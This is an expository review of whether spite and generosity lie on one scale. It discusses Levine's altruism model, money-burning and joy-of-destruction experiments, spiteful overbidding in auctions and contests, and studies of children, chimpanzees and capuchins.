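Someone with a w of 0.3 would pay up to 30 cents to give a stranger a dollar, and someone with a w of −0.3 would pay up to 30 cents to destroy a stranger's dollar. People who pay to destroy a stranger's money should therefore never pay to give a stranger money.

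On the separate-motive view, a desire to harm exists alongside whatever generosity a person has. Destroyers might then give as much as anyone else.

### A weight that depends on the partner

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, started with a single weight, w, that each player puts on the other's payoff, and found that it could not explain ultimatum games. The data came from the last of ten rounds in four countries, with demands grouped into $5, $6 and $7 out of $10. Responders accepted 65 percent of the $7 demands. For the model to produce that rate, the largest group of players would have to be indifferent between taking the remaining $3 and rejecting, so that 3 + 7w = 0 and w is about −0.43. As proposers, this group demanded $6, although people that spiteful should demand $7, which would be worth 3.71 to them after allowing for rejections, compared with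 3.43 for $6.

Levine's solution was to let the weight depend on both people:

w = (a + λb) / (1 + λ)

Here a is the person's own type, from −1 (spiteful) to 1 (altruistic), and b is her belief about the other person's type. λ, which is the same for everyone, sets how much that belief matters. A responder who sees a $7 demand infers that the proposer is spiteful, so she puts less weight on his money.

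With λ at 0.45, three types fit the data reasonably well: 28 percent of people are altruistic (0.29), 52 percent are "normal" (−0.22) and 20 percent are spiteful (−0.9). The formula then gives these weights:

| Her own type | Altruistic partner | Normal partner | Spiteful partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Normal | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Spiteful | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

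An altruistic person would pay up to 29 cents to give a dollar to another altruist, and up to 8 cents to destroy a dollar belonging to a spiteful person. The same person can therefore help a kind partner and harm an unkind one, which the separate-motive view allows.

In other respects the model is close to the single-scale view. People differ in only one number, and the weight falls from top to bottom in every column of the table, so a more altruistic person is always less willing to harm any given partner. When everyone faces the same low offer, the people who reject it should therefore be the least generous. Most of the studies described earlier did not find this pattern.

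The formula could fit those results if λ also differed between people. Someone with a type of 0.29 and a λ of 1 would still pay up to 29 cents to give an altruist a dollar, and she would pay up to 30 cents to destroy a spiteful person's dollar. If λ varied independently of a, retaliation would be largely a separate trait.

The model did well in a second game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab most of a growing pot or pass. Levine calculated that players' choices fell short of the best available by about 1.5 cents per game if they had these preferences, and by about 14.5 cents if they were selfish. But the model cannot explain ordinary giving in dictator games. Every player puts a weight below 1 on other people's money, so the model predicts that nobody would give up a dollar just to make a stranger a dollar richer.

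Levine's model also predicts that people will harm strangers who have not provoked them. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger would guess that his type is the population average, −0.21. A normal person then puts a weight of about −0.22 on the stranger's money, and a spiteful person about −0.69. Both types, together 72 percent of people, should therefore pay to destroy his money at any price below 22 cents per dollar destroyed. Levine predicted more cautiously that 20 percent or more would do so if the price were low enough.

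### Spite in evolutionary biology

Biologists define spite by its consequences. In the sense that goes back to William Hamilton, an act is spiteful if it reduces the lifetime reproduction of both the actor and the recipient, and altruistic if it costs the actor and benefits the recipient. Natural selection can favour either when

r × B > C

where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient and r is their genetic relatedness compared with the population average. For a harmful act B is negative, so r must be negative too. If an act costs the actor one offspring and the recipient six, r has to be below −1/6. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, list red fire ants, a parasitic wasp and certain bacteria among the organisms that behave spitefully.

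Bacteria have no motives, so this kind of spite is different from valuing another's loss. People can also value another's loss without being spiteful in Hamilton's sense. Someone who enjoys ruining a rival and profits from it has a spiteful motive, but the act is selfish by Hamilton's definition. A responder who gains a lasting reputation for toughness by rejecting a low offer is not spiteful in his sense either, even if she enjoyed the proposer's loss.

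Hamilton's condition puts altruism and spite on one scale, but the sign of r, the relatedness term, depends on which two individuals are interacting. The same animal can sacrifice itself for a close relative and harm a non-relative at its own expense, so the condition doesn't imply that spiteful individuals are less altruistic in general.

Other models explain spite without genetic relatedness. Patra and colleagues mention small populations, changing social networks and a tendency to meet people unlike oneself. Zachary Fulker and colleagues published the network result in 2021, using simulated agents. It suggests how costly harm could spread but can't show which people inflict it or whether they are also generous.

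### Paying to destroy a stranger's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, had groups of four people, most of them students, earn money by betting. Two members of each group also received extra money because of their place in the alphabet. Everyone could then pay to "burn" other people's money, at a price of 2 to 25 pence per pound. In the main sessions, 62.5 percent of participants did so, and the average person had almost half of her earnings burned. The price had no detectable effect on whether people burned money, although they burned less at 25 pence.

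Much of this burning had motives other than spite. Richer players lost more, and disadvantaged players targeted undeserved gifts in particular, which suggests envy or a sense of unfairness. Some favoured players seem to have burned others' money because they expected to lose their own.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove unfairness from the situation. In their "joy-of-destruction" game, 40 students in Tilburg earned money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round, both members of a pair could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings at no cost to themselves. Partners had equal expected earnings, and students who had earned less in a round did not destroy more. In the open version, victims could see what their partner had done. In the hidden version, chance also destroyed some of their money, so they usually couldn't tell whether their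 partner was to blame.

Later experiments charged participants for destruction, or prevented the target from destroying anything himself. The last three rows of this table come from *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of such experiments.

| Experiment | Price per dollar destroyed | Could the target destroy too? | How often people destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
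| Money burning with unequal earnings | 2 to 25 cents | Yes | 62.5% of people |
| Joy of destruction, hidden | Free | Yes | 39.4% of decisions |
| Joy of destruction, open | Free | Yes | 8.5% of decisions |
| One-shot version, hidden | 20 cents | Yes | 25.8% of people |
| One-shot version, open | 20 cents | Yes | 10% of people |
| Online version with a passive target | Free | No | About 11% of people |

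Fear probably explains a good deal of the destruction in the first five rows. In the one-shot experiment, 56 percent of those who destroyed in the hidden version and 86 percent in the open version expected their partner to do the same, so they may have been retaliating in advance. In a "first-strike" game that Jeon and Mago describe, a player could pay to wipe out the other's earnings and leave him unable to strike back. The destruction rate was 77.8 percent when both players could strike and zero when only one could. In a simpler version, the rates were about 50 percent and 4 percent. The highest rate in their review for targets who could not strike back was 15.5 percent.

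*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies and found that people reduced others' earnings in about 30 percent of cases. This average is not very informative about unprovoked harm, because the data include feuds and rounds of counter-punishment, in which people are often provoked. In the subset of money-burning and joy-of-destruction experiments, people destroyed others' earnings less often when they had to pay to do it.

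These results conflict with Levine's estimates. If 72 percent of people put a negative weight on a stranger's money, about that many should destroy it when doing so is free and they have nothing to fear, but only about 11 percent did. The likely mistake is to read ultimatum rejections as a sign of general ill will, when most responders turn hostile only after a low offer. Levine had already noticed a similar problem in an experiment with four-player groups, which produced very little spite. He took this as evidence that people retaliate for bad treatment itself, not just because it reveals the other person's type.

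The 11 percent may not all be spiteful either. Someone who wants to be ahead of others has a reason to destroy even from a position of equality. Abbink and Sadrieh acknowledge this possibility, although Jeon and Mago argue that equal expected endowments rule out fairness motives. Boredom may matter too, since one experiment found significantly less destruction when participants had something else to do.

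A wish to be ahead can easily be mistaken for spite. In *Egalitarian Envy*, Häger, Oud and Schunk (2012) let German schoolchildren aged 7 to 10 choose between six sweets for themselves and eight for another child, or five for themselves and three for the other. The other child was passive, yet 31.8 percent gave up a sweet to leave that child five sweets worse off. The gap is two sweets either way, so a wish for equality can't explain the choice. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a child makes this choice if her envy parameter (α) exceeds her guilt parameter (β) by more than 0.5, even if she doesn't want the other child to lose anything once she is ahead.

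### Do destroyers give less?

Sadrieh and Schröder (2016), in *Materialistic, pro-social, anti-social, or mixed*, let the same people give money to strangers and destroy strangers' money. About a third did both, which nobody should do if the single-scale view is right. Most of the rest either kept everything or gave without destroying. Within the mixed group, those who gave more also destroyed more, and comparisons between their own and others' payoffs did not seem to matter.

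Sadrieh and Schröder (2012) had already found such a group in *The Desire to Influence Others*, and they interpreted it as the title suggests: some people may like to affect what happens to others, for better or worse. A less interesting possibility is that some participants try every option they see. They would then fall into the mixed group, and the most active among them would both give and destroy a lot. The positive correlation applies only to people who did both, so it doesn't show that destroyers are more generous than non-destroyers.

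In a study of herders in southern Namibia, about 32 percent paid to reduce another's income. Jeon and Mago report that 16 percent of these destroyers had also made above-median contributions to a public good, and present this as a sign that generosity and destruction coexist. But if the two were unrelated, close to half of the destroyers should have been above the median, unless many people contributed exactly the median amount. As worded, then, the figure suggests that destroyers were less cooperative. If it instead means 16 percent of all participants, about half of the destroyers were above the median, as we would expect if the traits were unrelated.

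Some influences change giving much more than destruction, or the reverse:

- Zhang and Ortmann, in *Pro-social or anti-social, or both?*, found that the set of available options strongly affected how much people gave and had a much weaker effect on how much they destroyed.
- In the 2016 experiment by Sadrieh and Schröder, full information and pressure to please the experimenter appeared to increase giving but did not affect destruction.
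- Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which religious cues raised dictator giving without reducing destruction.
- They also describe a study of Chinese students in which those more exposed to COVID-19 became more antisocial while their prosocial behaviour did not change.

If each person placed a single weight on others' payoffs, anything that raised it should increase giving and reduce destruction. But a small rise in everyone's weight could turn many non-givers into givers without changing the behavior of the few committed destroyers. This possibility explains the results for the Chinese students less easily, although their level of exposure was not randomly assigned.

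### Evidence for a single scale

Personality questionnaires offer more support for the single-scale view. In 2018 Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed that traits such as psychopathy, sadism, egoism and spitefulness share a common core, a tendency to pursue one's own advantage while disregarding, accepting or provoking harm to others. If people who score high on spitefulness also tend to be callous and selfish, spite looks like an extreme lack of concern for others. Behavioural evidence fits this view to some extent. Jeon and Mago cite a study that linked narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy to more destruction, though they call the evidence on personality overall "decidedly mixed". In the New Zealand study described earlier, the cooperation and punishment factors also had a modest negative correlation.

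However, the common core covers both indifference and malice. A person who would take a stranger's money for her own benefit and a person who would pay to destroy it can both score high, though only the second puts a negative weight on the stranger's money. Low concern for others might remove a reason not to harm them without creating a wish to harm them, and a generous person might have that wish towards some targets. In the Leipzig battery of games, money burning didn't load consistently on the same factor across experimental conditions.

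A better test would measure giving and destruction several times in the same people. Each decision would concern a different anonymous, passive stranger who starts out poorer than the participant, so that neither fear nor envy is a reason to destroy. Participants could pay a little to make the stranger much richer in some decisions and much poorer in others. Repetition would distinguish people who reliably do both from those who choose at random or try everything once.

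Suppose 500 of 1,000 participants reliably give and 110 reliably destroy. If the two traits are unrelated, about 55 people should do both. The single-scale view predicts that almost nobody will do both, and so does Levine's model if participants have no reason to think better of one stranger than another. A number well above 55 would be evidence for a general desire to influence others.

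## Relative payoffs in auctions and contests

Few people destroy a stranger's money when he can't strike back, but people may behave differently when they are competing with him. In many auctions, a bidder who expects to lose can still raise the price the winner pays. Companies sometimes have a commercial reason to do this, because a competitor's loss can bring them gains later, as Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham point out in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*. Hurting an anonymous rival in a laboratory brings no such gains, so some economists have taken high bids there as a sign of spite.

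Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, gave bidders this utility function:

U = own surplus − a × rival's surplus

The winner's surplus is what the object is worth to him minus what he pays, and the loser's is zero. The number a is the weight w from the previous section with its sign reversed. The formula can also be written as

U = (1 − a) × own surplus + a × (own surplus − rival's surplus)

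Bids can reveal that a bidder cares about relative payoffs, but they can't show whether this concern amounts to spite. It is equally consistent with wanting the rival to lose and with wanting to come out ahead.

### Bidding to lose at a higher price

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder should bid exactly what the object is worth to her. A higher bid would only add cases in which she wins and pays more than that.

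A bidder with a positive a has a reason to go higher. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a private value between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and both follow the same bidding rule b(v). If she raises her bid slightly, there are two effects:

- With probability 1 − v, the rival has the higher value and wins. He pays her bid, so each extra cent she bids costs him a cent, which is worth a cents to her.
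- Occasionally the increase makes her win against a rival whose value is almost the same as hers. She then pays b(v) for something worth v. She also misses the satisfaction of seeing him make the same loss, so winning costs her (1 + a)(b(v) − v) in total. The steeper the bidding rule, the fewer rivals a given increase overtakes, so this cost has to be divided by the slope, b′(v).

At the best bid the two effects balance:

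a(1 − v) = (1 + a)(b(v) − v) / b′(v)

A straight line of the form b(v) = v + k(1 − v) satisfies this equation. Its slope is 1 − k, which gives a(1 − k) = (1 + a)k and therefore k = a / (1 + 2a). The bid is

b(v) = v + a(1 − v) / (1 + 2a)

which is the formula of Morgan and colleagues in a different arrangement. With an a of 0.5, a bidder whose value is 0.40 bids 0.55. If the rival's value is 0.80, he wins and pays 0.55 instead of 0.40. If his value is 0.30, he bids 0.475, and she wins and loses 0.075. Overbidding is greatest among people with low values, who will probably lose and can therefore raise the rival's price at little risk.

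### The same motive in a contest

In a lottery contest, two players spend x and y to compete for a prize V, and neither gets the money back. The first player wins with probability x / (x + y), as if they were buying raffle tickets. Her utility is

U = V(x − ay) / (x + y) − x + ay

Spending a little more changes it at the rate (1 + a)Vy / (x + y)² − 1. This is zero at her best choice, and since both players are in the same position, x equals y, so

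x = (1 + a)V / 4

Selfish players would each spend V / 4, which is $2 for a prize of $8. Players with an a of 0.5 would each spend $3. Winning is worth V to them for the prize itself and another aV because the rival doesn't get it. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, describes a more general model in which spending also rises with concern for relative payoffs.

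Of the 30 experimental studies of contests in Sheremeta's review, 28 found that participants bid significantly more than the prediction for selfish, risk-neutral players. The median overbid was 72 percent, and the significant results ranged from 10 to 256 percent. In some experiments the average participant lost money.

Morgan and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that people consistently bid above their values in sealed-bid second-price auctions. People overbid much less in English auctions, where the price rises openly until one bidder is left. Concern for relative payoffs could explain the difference. While three or more bidders remain, the next person to drop out doesn't set the final price, so only the last two have a reason to go beyond their values. But bidders may also notice a mistake more easily when they can see the price pass their value.

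### Joy of winning, risk aversion and error

If concern about relative payoffs were the only cause of overbidding in a two-player contest, the overbidding rate would equal a. At least three other causes are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Experiment | Relative-payoff concern | Joy of winning | Risk aversion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | Overbidding, mostly at low values | The same overbidding at every value | Bids equal to values | Bids above or below values |
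| Lottery contest | Overbidding | Overbidding | Underbidding | Overbidding if people have plenty to spend |
| Contest for a prize of zero | No spending | Some spending | No spending | Some spending |
| Prize divided in proportion to spending | The same overbidding | Less overbidding | No underbidding | Less overbidding if the rule is easier to understand |
| Computer rival | No overbidding | Overbidding may continue | No change | No change |

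Risk aversion can explain high bids in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, because a higher bid makes winning more certain. Morgan and colleagues proved that for any given level of spite a, some degree of risk aversion produces exactly the same bids in this auction. Two selfish bidders would bid half their values, and two with an a of 1 would bid two-thirds. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman found bids of about two-thirds, which fits either spite or risk aversion.

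Second-price auctions are more informative because bidding one's value is best for a selfish person whatever her attitude to risk. Most behavioural models that predict overbidding in first-price auctions therefore fail to predict it in second-price ones, as *An Externality-Robust Auction* points out. In third-price auctions, risk aversion should lower bids, but people bid more than the risk-neutral prediction. Mill (2017), in *The spite motive in third price auctions*, showed that spite would raise bids above that prediction, but so would anticipated regret.

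Joy of winning is harder to rule out in contests. If winning is worth an extra w, each player spends (V + w) / 4, which is what relative-payoff concern predicts when w equals aV. A prize of zero separates the two explanations, because a player who cares only about payoffs then has nothing to take from the rival. In a four-player experiment that Sheremeta describes, more than 40 percent of people still spent money when the prize was zero, and those who spent more also tended to spend more on a real prize (a correlation of 0.31). Some may have been confused or thought the experimenter wanted them to bid.

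In *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions*, Cooper and Fang (2008) found evidence of both joy of winning and spite. They gave bidders rough information about the rival's value, or let them buy it. This information is useless to a selfish bidder, who should bid her own value anyway. Small and medium overbids were more common when bidders thought the rival's value was similar to their own, which fits joy of winning. Large overbids were more common when bidders thought the rival's value was much higher, which fits spite, because a large overbid is then unlikely to win and likely to raise the price the rival pays.

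Bidders may also retaliate. In *Spite and Counter-Spite in Auctions*, Nishimura, Cason and colleagues (2007) modelled auctions in which bidders know each other's values, and found experimental behaviour broadly consistent with their predictions. The bidder with the lower value overbids, and the one with the higher value underbids in response. Suppose she values the item at $50, he values it at $80, and she bids $79. He could outbid her, pay $79 and gain $1. If he bids $70 instead, he gives up that dollar, and she pays $70 for something worth $50 to her. If he does this because she bid aggressively, he is showing negative reciprocity.

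Error seems to account for much of the overbidding in contests. In another four-player experiment, with a prize of 120, selfish players should have spent 22.5 each. Average spending was 29.3 when people had 60 to spend and 21.0 when they had 40, very close to the 30 and 20 expected from random choices. A concern for relative payoffs can't easily explain why overbidding disappeared with the smaller budget. However, people might also have spent more freely because they had more money.

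Relative-payoff concern also doesn't explain why overbidding rose with the number of players in an experiment Sheremeta describes. The rate was 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. If people mind each rival's payoff equally, such concern predicts a rate of *a* for any number of players. People also came closer to the selfish prediction when the prize was divided in proportion to spending, although this leaves the incentive to reduce the rival's payoff unchanged.

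### Replacing the rival with a computer

Morgan and colleagues proposed having people bid against machines, which should reduce spiteful overbidding but leave the effects of risk aversion unchanged. Sheremeta cites a contest experiment in which people overbid less against computers. However, participants knew in advance what the computers would do, so the experiment made the decision easier as well as removing the human rival.

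Cox (2017), in *Rent-seeking and competitive preferences*, compared two-player contests against a human and against a computer and found no overall difference in bids. This is strong evidence against relative-payoff concern as the main cause of overbidding in that contest. The type of rival affected impulsive and reflective people differently, however, so the motive may matter for some people. Sheremeta's later eight-part experiment, *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, found support for mistakes, joy of winning and relative-payoff concern as explanations, but impulsivity was the most important factor.

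### Measuring spite separately

Kirchkamp and Mill (2019), in *Spite vs. risk*, used a second-price all-pay auction, in which the higher bidder gets the object but both bidders pay the lower bid. Risk-averse people should bid less than the risk-neutral prediction whatever the object is worth to them, while spiteful people should bid more, except when they value the object highly.

The 138 participants in Jena who played this auction overbid at low and middle values and underbid at high ones. The spite model fitted best with an a of 0.66, and allowing for risk aversion did not improve the fit. The underbidding is weak support for spite, because the selfish prediction at high values is so high that anyone reluctant to bid that much would underbid. It is about 140 for someone with a value of 90 out of 100, and it grows without limit as the value approaches 100. The overbidding may not be typical,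 since Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007), in *Less fighting than expected*, found systematic underbidding in auctions of the same type.

Kirchkamp and Mill also measured each person's spite with a questionnaire, a task in which losing bidders could raise the winner's price, and a series of choices that set payoffs for oneself and another person. In the all-pay auction, people overbid by 3.7 more points for each additional unit of their combined spite score (standard error 1.67). Among 106 others who played a first-price auction, spite scores did not predict average overbidding (0.05, standard error 0.40).

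In the choices between payoffs, people never gained by reducing the other person's money, and in half of the sets doing so cost them nothing. Only 18 percent ever did it. If everyone had an a of 0.66, nearly everyone would have done it. Either competition makes people far more spiteful than they are when choosing between payoffs, or the auction estimate includes joy of winning and error.

### Do generous people bid less?

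Very few studies relate a person's bidding to their generosity. The most direct test is *Vickrey Auction vs BDM* (Flynn, Kah and Kerschbamer, 2015), which first measured how participants weigh their own payoffs against others', then had them bid for a lottery ticket in either a second-price auction or a procedure with no rival. Altruistic people should bid less when there is a rival, because a lower bid saves the rival money, and spiteful people should bid more. The results confirmed neither prediction. Participants bid less overall in the auction, but the altruistic ones did not account for the difference.

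Kirchkamp and Mill measured generosity with another set of choices about dividing money. After adjusting for spite, risk aversion and other traits, they found that generous people bid no less than others in the first-price auction. In the all-pay auction, generous people bid slightly more, if anything (0.41 points for each point of generosity, standard error 0.24).

The correlation between spite and generosity was −0.16, which may understate the link. The three measures of spite barely correlated with one another, and the reliability of the combined score was only about 0.12. Under the attenuation formula given earlier, the true correlation could be close to −0.5. That calculation assumes that the three measures reflect a single trait, which is doubtful because they correlate so weakly.

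Sheremeta cites an experiment by Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues which suggests that people who bid aggressively need not be ungenerous. In it, both spiteful and inequality-averse people worked harder than others to win contests. Inequality-averse people have a reason to compete when they might fall behind, but also to share when they are ahead.

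## Children and other animals

Adults have had years to learn when to share and when to retaliate. If a single disposition produced both behaviors, we might expect them to appear at about the same age in children and in the same animal species. Four-year-olds and chimpanzees can do both, though in some experiments children retaliate specifically against the person who harmed them years before they return favors specifically to the person who helped them. These findings don't show whether the children who retaliate are also the ones who share, and very few studies have checked.

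### Paying back harm and paying back help

The best evidence that children retaliate before they start returning favours is *Paying Back People Who Harmed Us but Not People Who Helped Us* (2019), which reports five experiments with 330 children aged 4 to 8. The children played a computer game with four characters they were told were other children. In the giving version, each character got a sticker and the child got none. One character then gave their sticker to the child. The child next received a second sticker and had to give it to one of the four. Chernyak (2019), in *Grudges come naturally to kids*, explains that children of every age chose at random, although nearly all of them remembered who had helped them. The helper had given away their only sticker, so even a wish for equality should have led the children to choose them.

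In the stealing version, one character took the child's sticker, and the child could later take a sticker from any of the four. Children now singled out the thief. They gave up nothing by retaliating, since they got a sticker whichever character they took it from. The game therefore shows whom children choose to harm but not whether they would give up anything to do it.

When the researchers asked whom they should give to, 7- and 8-year-olds picked the helper and younger children picked at random. Children were much more likely to repay the helper after hearing a short story about two children who returned each other's favours. Chernyak concludes that children have to learn to return favours. This doesn't prove that revenge comes naturally, because a 4-year-old has had plenty of time to learn it too.

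Other experiments have found gratitude at much younger ages. In *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023) showed 48 four-year-olds in Leipzig a video of another child choosing twice between a sweet for each of them and a sweet only for the child in the video. When the participants then faced the same choice, 20 of 24 with a generous partner chose one sweet each, and 22 of 24 with a selfish partner left the partner with nothing. Vaish, Hepach and Tomasello (2018) describe an experiment in which 3-year-olds, but not 2-year-olds, shared more with a puppet that had shared with them. Vaish's team then found that 3-year-olds were especially generous to someone who had meant to help them. In *Children Cheat to Return a Favor*, some 5-year-olds put returning a favour above honesty.

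The number of partners may explain the disagreement. A child who feels generous towards everyone after being treated kindly will share with a single partner, but may choose at random among four. The younger children in Chernyak's game may have felt grateful without seeing any reason to repay the helper in particular, although they did take revenge on the thief.

Even infants seem to expect strangers to return both favours and harm to each other, according to *Infants expect some degree of positive and negative reciprocity between strangers*. But expecting others to repay favours is different from repaying them.

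### Having less and having more

Children object to having less than another child before they object to having more. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Peter Blake and colleagues had 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 accept or reject unequal splits. Rejecting a split left both children with nothing. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies rejected splits that gave them less. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also rejected splits that gave them more.

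The age at which children begin to reject a larger share is uncertain. Ulber and Tomasello (2016) cite experiments that put it at 8 or 9. But Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) tested 120 Finnish children in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* and found that even 5-year-olds preferred to throw something away rather than keep an unfair share. Rejecting a larger share is also a poor measure of generosity. If a child turns down four sweets when another child would get one, the other child loses that sweet, so a kind child might accept.

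McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken (2014) asked in *Children reject inequity out of spite* why children reject a smaller share. The Yale Daily News describes the choice using Skittles, and this table shows how many each child ends up with.

| | Child accepts | Child rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting takes the other child's sweets away | 1 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| The other child already has the sweets | 1 and 4 | 0 and 4 |

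Children aged 4 to 9, unlike adults, rejected a bad deal more often when rejecting it took the other child's sweets away (top row) than when the other child kept them (bottom row). Frustration at the deal should lead to equal rejection in both rows. McAuliffe and colleagues call the children's behaviour spite, but a child who only minds having less would behave in the same way, because rejecting closes a gap of three sweets in the top row and widens it to four in the bottom row.

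Frustration also plays some part. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, children rejected some smaller shares even when no other child would receive the larger one, though they rejected more when another child would.

### Spiteful and altruistic types from 8 to 17

Fehr, Glätzle-Rützler and Sutter (2013), in *The development of egalitarianism, altruism, spite and parochialism in childhood and adolescence*, gave 717 Austrian pupils three choices about money. Each pupil chose between these pairs of payoffs, with their own payoff first:

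- (1, 1) or (1, 0)
- (1, 1) or (1, 2)
- (1, 1) or (2, 0)

The researchers classed pupils as spiteful if they gave the other pupil as little as possible every time. Altruistic pupils gave the other pupil as much as possible in the first two choices, and egalitarian pupils chose equality in both. A few pupils fitted none of these types.

| Age | Spiteful | Altruistic | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
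| 8–9 | 42% | 17% | 37% |
| 10–11 | 26% | 24% | 45% |
| 12–13 | 23% | 44% | 30% |
| 14–15 | 17% | 48% | 32% |
| 16–17 | 14% | 60% | 26% |

The apparent shift from spite to altruism as children grow up may not be movement along a single scale, because the classification puts each pupil in only one type and can't identify someone who is both generous and spiteful. The first two choices also didn't require pupils to give up any points. In the third, where choosing equality meant giving up a point, between 6 and 14 percent chose it, with no clear trend across ages.

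Spite at ages 8 and 9 may also depend heavily on the reward. Fehr and colleagues mention an unpublished experiment in which children this age played for sweets. In it, 79 percent chose (1, 1) over (1, 0), so at most 21 percent could count as spiteful. In the money experiment, 54 percent chose (1, 1). In the third choice, 54 percent chose the equal option when playing for sweets and only 6 percent when playing for money.

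Random choices can't explain the 42 percent. A selfish pupil has no reason to prefer either option in the first two choices and might pick at random. Pupils who did so would choose (1, 0) and then (1, 2), which fits none of the named types, as often as they followed the spiteful pattern. Only about 4 percent of the youngest pupils fell outside the named types.

Spite also depended on the recipient. Some pupils made choices about a classmate and others about a pupil at another school. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 7 percent of the first group were spiteful, compared with 30 percent of the second. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 23 percent of pupils this age would be spiteful to an outsider but not to a classmate. That can't happen if each pupil puts a single fixed weight on other people's money, but it could if the weight varies with the partner, as in Levine's model.

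### Preschoolers who pay to punish

*The roots of cooperation* (Bašić, Bindra and colleagues, 2024) provides rare evidence on whether the young children who cooperate are also the ones who punish. In Austrian kindergartens, 929 children aged 3 to 6 played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each child either kept one token or gave the partner two. They could exchange tokens for small presents. Some of the children then got an extra token and watched two children from another kindergarten play a round. They could keep the token or throw it into a box to destroy the earnings of anyone who had defected in that round.

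When there was a defector to punish, 55 percent of the children gave up the token to do so. Children who had cooperated more often were slightly more likely to punish (correlation 0.12, p = 0.045). Those figures imply about 270 potential punishers, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.24. Noise may also have made the link look somewhat weaker than it is.

This gives strong reciprocity a little support, but some children may simply have enjoyed throwing the token into the box. The experiment had no version in which throwing it left the defectors' earnings unchanged. Children also couldn't punish cooperators, so we can't tell how many would have punished them too.

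The threat of punishment made even these young children more cooperative. They cooperated 68 percent of the time when an observer could punish them, compared with 24 to 29 percent in the other conditions. Among defectors, 61 percent of those punished by losing their tokens cooperated in the next round, compared with 35 percent of those who went unpunished.

### What the order of appearance can show

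If children retaliate at 4 but only start repaying favours at 7, retaliation and gratitude could be separate traits, or they could belong to one trait if gratitude requires an ability that develops later. *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity* offers an example. Preschoolers took a false-belief test, which checks whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. Children were likely to reject unfair ultimatum offers whether or not they passed, but only those who passed responded to a fair offer by dividing things fairly when their own turn came.

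A child with a single disposition to treat people as they treat her might at first return only bad treatment. Differences between tasks can also make one form of reciprocity falsely appear to develop before the other, since choosing one helper out of four may be harder than responding to a single partner.

Appearing at the same age would not show that two behaviours share a source either. Children lose their milk teeth at about the age they learn to read, for example. None of these studies ran the more informative test, which is to follow the same children for several years and see whether those who retaliate early also repay favours early, or whether a change in one behaviour predicts a later change in the other.

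### Chimpanzees and capuchins

Chimpanzees retaliate against thieves. Jensen, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (2007), let captive chimpanzees pull a rope that collapsed a table, putting the food on it out of another chimpanzee's reach. Kenneally, in *Simian crime and punishment*, reports that they pulled it about 30 percent of the time when they could see food they couldn't reach, whether or not another chimpanzee was eating it. The rate rose to 50 percent when the other chimpanzee had stolen the food by sliding the table away, according to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*. The increase after theft looks like revenge, but the 30 percent looks like frustration, because seeing another chimpanzee eat made no difference.

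Chimpanzees don't seem to punish on behalf of others. In an experiment by Katrin Riedl, described in National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged*, a chimpanzee could open a trapdoor to make stolen food fall out of the thief's reach. Chimpanzees that had only watched the theft did this no more often than when the experimenter took the food away. Outside such experiments, *Human and nonhuman norms* cites reports of chimpanzees and pigtailed macaques intervening impartially in others' conflicts.

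*Monkeys express spite toward those who have more* (Hathaway, 2016) reports a Yale experiment in which capuchin monkeys collapsed a partner's table even when the partner merely had more food. According to the Yale Daily News, they did so equally often whether the partner had pulled the food over or the experimenter had moved it. Chimpanzees, by contrast, responded to theft but not to having less, so retaliation for theft and spite toward those who have more can evidently occur separately.

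Chimpanzees can also be generous. In *With a Little Help from a Friend*, chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary fetched a stick for a person who couldn't reach it, with or without a reward, as 18-month-old children did in a similar experiment. They are less generous with food. The Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* describes experiments in which chimpanzees who couldn't get food themselves neither helped nor harmed another chimpanzee. In Benozio and colleagues' study, apes who could feed a partner without losing anything themselves did so 58 percent of the time, little more than chance.

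Benozio and colleagues tested ten chimpanzees and two bonobos with an apparatus rigged so that a partner seemed to have chosen either to feed them (generous) or not to (selfish). The apes fed generous partners 75 to 80 percent of the time, about as often as the four-year-olds did, and selfish partners about 50 percent of the time. The children had fed only 2 of 24 selfish partners. The apes were thus about as ready as the children to return generosity but less ready to return selfishness, the opposite of what we would expect from a "retaliation first" account. The comparison is loose, because each ape made ten choices in each condition and each child made only one. Withholding food is also milder than destroying it, as chimpanzees do when another chimpanzee steals their food.

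### Punishment in fish and birds

Punishment doesn't require anything like human generosity. Cleaner fish eat parasites off other fish, known as clients, but sometimes eat their mucus instead. *Human and nonhuman norms* lists clients' punishment of such cleaners as an example of second-party punishment. The client may get better service afterwards, so punishing the cleaner could benefit the client overall.

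The same review describes punishment where there is no cooperation to protect. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and may destroy the whole nest if the hosts reject the eggs. The cowbird is exploiting the host and punishes it for resisting.

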